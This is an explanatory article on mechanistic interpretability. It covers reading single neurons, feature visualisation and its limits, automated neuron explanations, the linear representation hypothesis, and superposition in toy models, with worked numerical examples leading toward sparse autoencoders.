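# Sparse autoencoders as an alternative to reading single neurons, and their extension to function spaces

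## Neurons, activations and features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger one to split them into parts that each stand for one recognisable thing. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network arrives at its output. An older and more obvious approach is to find out what activates each of the network's neurons, its smallest units. This works well for some neurons, but many others respond to several things with no visible connection between them. This is the main reason sparse autoencoders came into wide use from 2023 on. Researchers have since also used them to study networks that predict the weather and the flow of fluids.

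The questions are how much we can learn about a network from a single neuron, what a sparse autoencoder adds, and how far we can trust the parts it finds. A layer with three neurons is enough to show most of the underlying ideas.

### A layer with three neurons

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. For example, a layer with two inputs and three outputs might add the inputs to get the first output, subtract input two from input one to get the second, and subtract input one from input two to get the third. The input (1, 2) then gives the sums 3, −1 and 1. The layer next applies a nonlinearity, a function that is not a weighted sum. Without nonlinearities, a chain of layers could do no more than a single layer can. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves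 positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the layer's output is (3, 0, 1).

This list is the layer's activation vector for that input. Each entry is the value of one neuron, so here the first neuron has the value 3, the second is off and the third has the value 1. A language model produces such a vector at each layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word), and an image model often produces one for every position in the picture.

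The same three numbers are the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. The arrow from the origin to that point has a direction, which need not run along any axis. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a researcher runs a three-neuron network on cats in various contexts, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from the origin to that point is a candidate for a "cat" direction, with a large component along neuron 1's axis, a smaller one along neuron 3's and none along neuron 2's.

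The dot product measures how strongly an input points along such a direction. It is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries, usually computed after scaling the direction to length one, which turns this direction into (0.916, 0, 0.401). For the activation vector (3, 0, 1), the dot product is 0.916 × 3 + 0 × 0 + 0.401 × 1, or about 3.15. A different input to the same layer, (2, −1), produces the activation vector (1, 3, 0), whose dot product is about 0.92. Both activation vectors have length √10, or about 3.16, so their dot products differ only because they are at different angles to the direction. Dividing each dot product by that length gives the cosine of the angle, called the cosine similarity, which is 0.996 for the first vector and 0.29 for the second. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.

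Reading a neuron is a special case of taking the dot product of the activation vector with a direction. For example, the dot product of (3, 0, 1) with (1, 0, 0) is 3, the value of the first neuron. A neuron is therefore one of infinitely many directions, and examining it before the others needs a justification.

### Why neurons come first

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the argument in its usual form, which depends on the nonlinearity. Suppose a network has no nonlinearity, and one layer produces the vector (3, 1). The next layer multiplies it by the weights (2, 1) and gets 7. Rotating both the vector and the weights by ninety degrees gives (−1, 3) and (−1, 2), and the result is (−1)(−1) + 3 × 2, which is again 7. The same holds in any number of dimensions and for any invertible linear transformation M. If M is applied to the vectors and M⁻¹ to the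 weights that follow, the new network computes exactly what the old one did with completely different coordinates, so there is no reason to study the old coordinates rather than the new ones.

Adding a ReLU between the two layers breaks the equivalence. The original vector (3, 1) has no negative entries, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the output is still 7. The rotated vector (−1, 3) becomes (0, 3), and the output is 6. Because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, the network's output now depends on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues call such a coordinate system a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for its axes.

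Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain both sorts of coordinates. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points to the hidden layers of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, where a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. The residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output, has no such operation. A single coordinate of the residual stream is therefore unlikely to have a meaning of its own, even if many directions in it do.

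Experiments confirm that the nonlinearity is what matters. In perhaps the most direct test, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) introduced activation functions that single out directions other than the usual axes. After training, the activations clustered only around the new directions. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) applied a random rotation to the first layer's sums in image classifiers, before the nonlinearity, and found that retraining could not undo the rotation and that accuracy fell significantly.

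It is less clear whether separately trained networks learn the same neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. Their neurons matched better than they did after a random rotation of the axes, and the match got steadily worse as the rotation grew. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* instead used a pair of untrained networks as the baseline, and by that standard the neurons of separately trained networks did not match. Both findings can be true, and together they make a fairly strong case that the axes matter within one network, but a weaker case that findings about individual neurons apply to other networks.

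A privileged basis also only encourages meanings to line up with neurons. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives one set of conditions under which they should. If a layer's values were an arbitrary linear mixture of the underlying variables in the data, almost every neuron would respond to a blend. But if only a few of those variables are present at a time and activations cannot be negative, the statistically best code has neurons that line up with individual variables. ReLU ensures the second condition. The first is an assumption about the world, but it is plausible because most photographs contain no cat and most sentences are not about bridges.

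### Features, and neurons with one meaning or several

Researchers hope to find features in a network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not any single neuron stands for it. This notion is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but then "cat plus car" would qualify as much as "cat", even though it seems to be a mixture of two features. They also considered counting only properties that people can understand, but objected that AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, might use a chemical pattern that no chemist has yet described. For their own work, they had in mind a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they conceded that this definition is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add a causal requirement. The activity of a feature should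 predict that the property is present, and changing that activity should change the network's related behaviour.

A monosemantic neuron responds to one kind of thing. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose value is large whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise. Turning this neuron up or down also moves the output towards or away from topics related to blue. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of thing. Under Barez and colleagues' stricter definition, its value must be large for at least two distinct concepts, and intervening on it must affect behaviour connected with both.

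Elhage and colleagues noted that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, clearly correspond to features such as curves at a certain angle, but that neurons like these seemed rare in large language models.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on how broadly one defines "one kind of thing". A neuron in an image classifier that fires for both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars has long been a standard example of polysemanticity. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in an essay of October 2026 that it detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely,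 as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His objection to the definition is reasonable, since a broad enough description will cover almost any pair of objects. The dobermann and snail results are stronger evidence than the label "pointed" itself, because they could have contradicted it.

### Activations as sums of a few directions

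A layer full of polysemantic neurons may still be orderly. Astral Codex Ten imagines a network where neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", neurons 1 and 3 mean "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 mean "bread". As directions these are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). If an input contains a cat at strength 2 and a chair at strength 1, the activation vector is

2 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (1, 0, 1) = (3, 2, 1).

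Each of the three directions in this layer stands for one thing, but every neuron contributes to two directions. Someone who studied neuron 1 alone would therefore see it respond to both cats and chairs.

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that real networks work roughly like this. Features are directions in activation space, and an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of them:

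h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ

Here h(x) is the activation vector for the input x, each φ is one feature's direction, and each α is that feature's strength in this input. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. The features can depend on the input in any complicated way, as "contains a cat" surely depends on pixels.

The set of directions is called a dictionary, and each direction is an atom. These terms come from sparse coding, a technique that rebuilds a vector from a small number of learned atoms. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the idea to work by Olshausen and Field in the late 1990s, which showed that a few atoms from a large set can efficiently represent natural signals. Sparsity means that nearly all the weights are zero for any one input. It is a separate assumption from linearity, but *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation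 and Steering in Language Models* (2025) includes it in the hypothesis. Under this version, a network has far more features than dimensions but typically uses only a small fraction of them at once.

Sparsity becomes useful once a dictionary has more atoms than there are neurons. We can add a fourth atom to the example, "key", with the direction (1, 1, 1). The vector (3, 2, 1) is still two parts cat and one part chair, but it is now also one part cat, minus one part bread, plus two parts key. Infinitely many other combinations also give this vector. Only the first uses just two atoms, so it is the best guess if few features are present at a time.

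Storing more features than there are neurons is called superposition, and it causes errors even in this toy case. The dot product of (3, 2, 1) with the bread direction, scaled to length one, is about 2.1, although the input contains no bread. The cat and chair directions both overlap with the bread direction, which produces a false signal. When directions are not at right angles, a dot product only estimates how strong a feature is.

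There are decent reasons to expect features to be linear. Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, and a neuron in the next layer can detect a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction. A feature represented nonlinearly would take several layers to detect.

The linear representation hypothesis is contested. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and a substantial part of this literature uses the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it. They distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. GPT2-small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around a circle, and other language models arrange numbers along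 a spiral when they add. A circle needs two dimensions, so a single direction can't represent it. These counterexamples don't refute the weak version, but it is rather too easy to defend, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question.

Lee and colleagues would therefore tie every claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best example is a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers tried to read the state of the board from the model's activations using linear probes, which are classifiers that use only weighted sums of the activations. They first trained the probes to tell black stones from white ones, and accuracy was 62 to 75%. It reached 99% when the probes had to tell the current player's stones from the opponent's. The model did represent the board linearly, although the first result alone suggested otherwise.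 Even 99% accuracy would not show that the model uses this information to choose its moves. Testing that requires changing the representation and observing the effect on the output.

Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right. Everything that sparse autoencoders produce therefore depends on whether it holds in the setting being studied. Because they can only return directions, they will return directions even for the days of the week, and their output alone cannot show whether a non-linear description would be better unless someone also tries one.

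## Interpreting single neurons with images and examples

The most direct way to find out what a neuron responds to is to search for inputs that activate it strongly. Researchers can construct these inputs or pick them out of a dataset, and since 2023 they have also used language models to describe what the inputs have in common.

### Constructing a picture

Activation maximisation constructs the input, which for an image classifier is a picture. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017) gave what became the standard recipe. It uses the same calculus as training but adjusts the input instead of the weights. The procedure starts from random noise and calculates, for every pixel, how fast the neuron's value would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. It then moves all the pixels a small step along the gradient and repeats both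 steps a few thousand times.

The three-neuron layer from earlier has only two inputs, so we can follow this by hand. Its first neuron adds the inputs, so its gradient is (1, 1) wherever the neuron is on. From a random start at (0.2, 0.1), a step of size 0.5 leads to (0.7, 0.6), and the neuron's value rises from 0.3 to 1.3. Nothing stops the rise, so the method needs a limit. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general objective in a form equivalent to this:

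x* = arg max over x of [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the neuron's value for the input x, R(x) is a regulariser that penalises unrealistic inputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The result always depends partly on the regulariser. For example, if λ is 1 and the penalty is half the sum of the squared inputs, the process settles at (1, 1). Doubling the weight on the second input's square moves the result to (1, 0.5), although the neuron is the same.

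For images, this dependence is unavoidable because, without a regulariser, the procedure produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that activate the neuron strongly but don't resemble anything in a photograph. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to operations inside the network that skip or merge pixels, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but it says the problem is not fully understood.

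One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or to blur the image at every step, but this also removes real edges. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image by small random amounts before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Researchers can also restrict the search to the outputs of an image generator. The pictures then look realistic, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the generator and which from the network under study.

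*Feature Visualization* also represents the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, its Fourier representation, and adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. It scales the frequencies so that they all carry equal energy, and it removes the correlations between colours. These changes don't affect which images are possible or which one is best, but following the steepest direction now produces less fine noise. The published pictures took 2,560 steps, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to five degrees and size changes of up to 5%.

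Most of these pictures show what activates a channel, which is the same neuron applied at every position in the image. The studies discussed below also mostly examine channels, so "neuron" here means either a channel or a neuron at a single position.

A single picture can be too specific. For one neuron, the procedure produced what looked like the top of a dog's head with two eyes. The researchers then generated several pictures at once, adding a term to the objective that pushed them to differ. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

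The recipe suited the networks of its time and works badly on deeper ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives this, together with the reliance on tricks, as the reason why feature visualisation did not spread further. Fel and colleagues found that pictures made for a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, had much more energy in the high frequencies than real photographs do. Their method, MACO, rules this out. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. MACO fixes all the magnitudes, r, at their average over the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. It then searches only over the phases, φ:

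x* = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ*))

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and φ* is the set of phases that gives the highest activation. Fel and colleagues vary the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. This halves the number of quantities to adjust, makes λ unnecessary and reduces the random transformations from about a dozen to two.

Using average magnitudes still assumes something about what images look like, though much less than using an image generator does. Fel and colleagues report clearly better pictures, but their benchmark covers only the network's output units, and one of its scores measures how closely a picture resembles photographs of the right class. A realistic picture may still be a poor guide to what a neuron in the middle of the network responds to.

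### Collecting examples and describing them

The second, simpler tool is to run a dataset through the network, sort the inputs by the neuron's value and look at the top few. Real inputs are varied and need no regulariser, and researchers can also look at those that activate the neuron only moderately. But things often occur together in real inputs. Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not reveal which of the two the neuron responds to. Activation maximisation was supposed to separate them, because everything in the constructed picture is there to raise the neuron's value.

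Looking through examples by hand is slow when a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automates this work. In the first step, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe it in *Automated Interpretability*, a language model receives a text with the neuron's value at each token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. In the second step, a model predicts the neuron's values from the explanation alone, and the explanation scores well if the predictions match the real values. OpenAI's announcement of the work, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, came with explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, all produced by GPT-4.

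Most of the scores were poor. OpenAI acknowledged this in its announcement, reposted by AI Singapore (2024), and added that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of humans. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after checking them. They also improved when the researchers trained the explained model with a different activation function. This suggests that the explainer was only part of the problem and that some neurons have no good short description.

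*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to the same explanations: whether a neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the proposed concept and on no others, and whether it plays a causal role in how the model handles that concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 had the most confidence had high error rates, and the tests showed little or no sign of a causal role.

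### Curves, cats and cars

The approach has had its clearest success in InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Only two of the paper's seven arguments for this interpretation rely on constructed pictures and top examples. The neurons also responded as expected to artificial curves. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, its value gradually fell and the next neuron's rose. The weights leading into the neurons had the form of a curve-detection procedure, and later neurons for circles and spirals used their output. Finally, the researchers set the weights by hand, based on their understanding, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

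This is about as good as evidence for the meaning of a neuron gets, although Olah and colleagues note that it can't rule out the neuron also responding to some rare second stimulus. Gathering the evidence also took a lot of work for a feature that many people would have guessed in advance. Olah and colleagues' example of an unexpected feature is a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which probably helps the network find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background.

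Deeper in the network, the same tools revealed that neuron 55 in the layer mixed4e responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues insisted that it wasn't responding to a feature shared by cats and cars, because the constructed pictures contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Cammarata, the second author, now defends nearly the opposite view. In his 2026 essay, he described a neuron as responding to pointed shapes, and it appears to be the same neuron or a very similar one. If so, the pictures didn't settle the question even for him, after years of looking at them.

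### When the picture is misleading

The method can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. The picture may give a false impression of the neuron, or it may be accurate but show a neuron that is the wrong unit to study. Better pictures would solve only the first problem.

Comparing different kinds of images for the same neuron shows how much the choice of image matters. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison with human participants. They saw images that activated an InceptionV1 neuron very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With constructed images, the ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time. With ordinary photographs,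 which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than lay people, and neurons that the researchers had picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test also consists of photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain how a network handles natural images. This seems to me to justify their choice of test, but it leaves out the main argument for constructed pictures, which is that they separate causes from correlations.

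Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. They then asked 323 people, recruited online, to choose the copy that activated the neuron more. Someone who knows that a neuron responds to a dog's eye and not to its whole face should do well at this. Participants were right about 67% of the time with constructed pictures, 66 to 67% with photographs and other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images. Constructed pictures therefore helped a little, but they had no measurable advantage over other reference images, even in the task that should have suited them best.

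Both experiments used InceptionV1. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first kind of test on 767 neurons from nine image models, with more than 1,900 participants. Photographs were more helpful for every model. The three studies used the 2017 recipe or an adaptation of it, so they don't show whether MACO's pictures would do better.

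A picture can also be entirely wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered InceptionV1 so that the pictures of its neurons no longer had anything to do with the network's behaviour. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the noise and half-finished pictures produced during activation maximisation. Suppose one neuron responds to feathers, another responds to donuts, and a new neuron receives signals from both. For a photograph, the classifier blocks the donut signal, so the new neuron copies the feather neuron. For anything else, it blocks the feather signal, so the gradient leads to a picture of a donut. The researchers could make the neurons display any pattern they liked, including the Mona Lisa. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

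Their second attack needed no classifier. Constructed pictures usually activate neurons far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the range photographs produce. The pictures constructed for all 512 neurons in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, then looked nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from an auditor.

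Few people will encounter a network sabotaged in this way, so the test on an ordinary InceptionV1 is more important. Geirhos and colleagues constructed the picture for the output neuron of a class, such as cats, and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by real photographs. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for the cat picture were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of other things were. The similarity rose only in the last third. They conclude that these pictures do not explain how networks process natural images. That is somewhat too strong, since people who saw such pictures in Borowski and colleagues' experiment predicted activations well above chance. But a picture can evidently activate an output neuron strongly while causing different activations in earlier layers than photographs do.

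There is also a mathematical limit on what a neuron's extremes can guarantee about its other values. Suppose we know which inputs give a neuron its highest and lowest values, and what those values are. If we always guess the midpoint between them, we are never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no other way of using this information can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that the function is a trained neural network. For every such function, another one in the same class has the same extremes but differs greatly elsewhere. The pictures may still often be informative in practice, since the theorem only concerns guarantees. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to generate hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside examples from a dataset.

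### When the neuron is the wrong unit

Neuron 55 in mixed4e illustrates the other failure. According to Olah and colleagues, the pictures of cats and cars were accurate, but the problem was that one neuron responded to both. This makes it harder to trace a network's computations. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues attributed such neurons to superposition.

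The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues found that larger models did not suffer less from this problem, even though they have more neurons. With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, and they did slightly worse on the newest designs than on InceptionV1, the oldest. This was an easy version of the task, in which one photograph activated the neuron about as strongly as possible and the other about as weakly as possible. Accuracy dropped sharply when the activations were less extreme. Photographs can't contain the artefacts of a constructed picture, so these results probably reflect the neurons themselves to a large extent.

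Examples can make a neuron look meaningful when it isn't. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran sentences from four collections of text through the language model BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that gave a neuron its highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling documents and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and coats. Anyone who used only one collection would have reached a clear but wrong interpretation. On average, the neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

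The researchers then replaced the neurons with random directions in BERT's activation space. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of lists of random sentences. These patterns arise partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activation vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ between collections.

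These "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final output vector, not of a hidden layer with a nonlinearity, so they were not neurons by Elhage and colleagues' definition. It is not very surprising, then, that they did no better than random directions. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in image classifiers often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

### Visualising a direction

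These tools also work on directions that don't correspond to single neurons. To visualise a direction v, we replace the neuron's value in the objective with the dot product h(x) · v, where h(x) is the layer's activation vector, and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and obtained a black-and-white mosaic. The researchers wrote that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether any existed. Fel and colleagues later used MACO to visualise directions that a separate method had extracted from ResNet-50, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

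A sparse autoencoder provides directions to interpret in place of single neurons. Researchers can still study these directions using pictures, lists of top examples and written explanations. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, applied automatic explanation to sparse autoencoders. It estimated that explaining 1.5 million latents from GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

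A constructed picture of a latent can be as misleading as one of a neuron. Coherent top examples are also weak evidence that a latent stands for one thing, since even random directions in BERT had them. A more convincing test would draw the examples from several datasets and compare them with those for random directions.

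## Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Neurons that fire for unrelated things, such as cats and cars, are common, even though their signal is ambiguous and one might expect training to remove that ambiguity. The best-known explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. Superposition works only if the errors it causes hurt the model's performance less than leaving some features out would. Elhage and colleagues examined this trade-off in a model small enough to work out much of it by hand.

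### A model with known features

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so Elhage and colleagues invented some. An input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

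W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and each column is that feature's direction in the hidden layer h. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each of these directions, which gives an estimate of each feature's strength. The biases b are constants added to the estimates. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. For example, an image classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart loses a lot if it misses floppy ears, so that feature would have a high importance.

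### Three features in two neurons

Suppose there are three features and two hidden neurons. We can point the features' directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The two neurons then have the values

h₁ = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

h₂ = (√3/2)x₂ − (√3/2)x₃

Neither neuron has a single meaning. The first rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3, and the second rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3.

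To read the features back, we need the dot products between the directions. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with either of the others, so WᵀW is

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of x₁ | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Estimate of x₂ | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Estimate of x₃ | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

If only feature 1 is present, x = (1, 0, 0) and the estimates are (1, −1/2, −1/2). The two negative numbers are interference, the false signal that one feature causes in the estimates of others. With b = 0, ReLU turns them into zeros, so the output equals x.

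If features 1 and 2 are both present, x = (1, 1, 0) and the hidden layer holds (1/2, √3/2). The estimates are (1/2, 1/2, −1), so the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The model still detects the correct two features, but at half their strength. Reconstruction is worse when all three are present. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rotated version of the same triangle and shows that (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) comes back as (0.3, 0, 0). If all three features have equal strength, their directions cancel out and the hidden layer is the same as for an empty input.

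Whether sharing neurons gives a lower error therefore depends on how often features occur together. Suppose that each of the three features is fully present with probability p and otherwise absent, and that the features are independent and equally important. With sharing, the squared error is 0 when at most one feature is present, 0.5 when two are, and 3 when all three are, so the expected error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a neuron each, drop feature 3 and always guess its average value, which gives an expected error of p(1 − p).

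| Probability that a feature is present | Expected error if all three share | Expected error if one is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.1 | 0.0165 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

Letting two features share a neuron produces less error than dropping one of them when each is present in fewer than a third of inputs. When each is present in 1% of inputs, dropping one produces about 65 times as much error as sharing. The error from dropping a feature is proportional to p, the fraction of inputs that contain it, while the error from sharing is roughly proportional to p², because sharing causes an error only when both features are present at once.

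All of this depends on the ReLU. Without it, even a single active feature would disturb the readings of the other two. With the best possible biases, the expected error of sharing would be 1.5p(1 − p), which is 1.5 times the error of dropping a feature, however rare the features are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result for two features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, but any linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

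### What training finds

We chose the triangle by hand, but training also produces such arrangements. In one experiment by Elhage and colleagues, the model had five features of different importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always present, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

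The same thing happened with 20 features in five dimensions, where each feature had 0.7 times the importance of the one before. A version of the model without the ReLU kept the five most important features at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the model began to store more than five as the features became sparser. The most important features were the last to share dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues mapped the switch in detail for two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the probability that a feature was present from 100% down to 1%. Depending on these two numbers, the second feature was ignored, had the dimension to itself, or shared it with the first by pointing the opposite way. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, which they call a phase change. In our table, the best arrangement also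 changes abruptly at one third, where the two errors are equal. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly in a comment on the paper and found one more arrangement. When both features are common and important, they can point the same way, so that the model confuses them. Researchers at Redwood Research repeated the experiments and found that the map looked quite different with other activation functions, so the exact boundaries are probably a poor guide to real networks.

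With many features the arrangements become oddly regular. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one. For a feature in our triangle, the denominator is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4, so D is 2/3, and the three features together use two dimensions. In the trained models, the values clustered around a few fractions that correspond to geometric shapes: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair and 2/5 for a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such a neat pattern would not hold for networks in general. It relied on all the features being alike. When they made one of five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite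 pairs and the model stopped representing the rare feature.

The same fraction is also called capacity. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis and colleagues, 2022) treats the hidden layer as having a limited capacity to be divided among the features. According to the summary in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the features that reduce the loss most each get a whole dimension, some of the least useful get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. Once training is complete, moving a little capacity between features that share should not reduce the loss, because otherwise training could still improve the model. This account is more a refinement of superposition than a rival to it, and it explains why one layer can contain both clean and mixed neurons.

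Only a limited number of features can share a given set of dimensions. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension of the space, but small interferences add up when many features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues use a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from a few measurements, to show that m must be at least proportional to n·p·log(1/p), where p is again the probability that a feature is present. At a given sparsity, the number of features that fit therefore grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Making features ten times rarer, from 10% to 1%, raises the maximum number of features about fivefold.

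### Which features end up together

The toy model also suggests why the things that share a neuron seem unrelated. In the experiments described so far, features occurred independently. When Elhage and colleagues made some features always occur together, training tended to put them at right angles, where they don't interfere. If there wasn't room for that, they ended up side by side, and with even less room they merged into one. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions along the same line.

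Features that share a neuron interfere with each other least when they rarely occur together, and such features are usually unrelated. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars fits this pattern, since close-ups of cats seldom include the front of a car. This explanation would be more convincing if someone had predicted the pairings in a real network from how often the features occur together.

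### Computing with shared neurons

The hidden layer of the basic toy model has no nonlinearity, so its coordinates are not strictly neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained models with a ReLU in the hidden layer, and in these the features lined up with neurons. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron had a single meaning as long as features were present at least half the time. When features were present 5 to 8% of the time, all five neurons were polysemantic and together stored eight features. However, the hidden ReLU did not help with this task, and the model bypassed it where possible.

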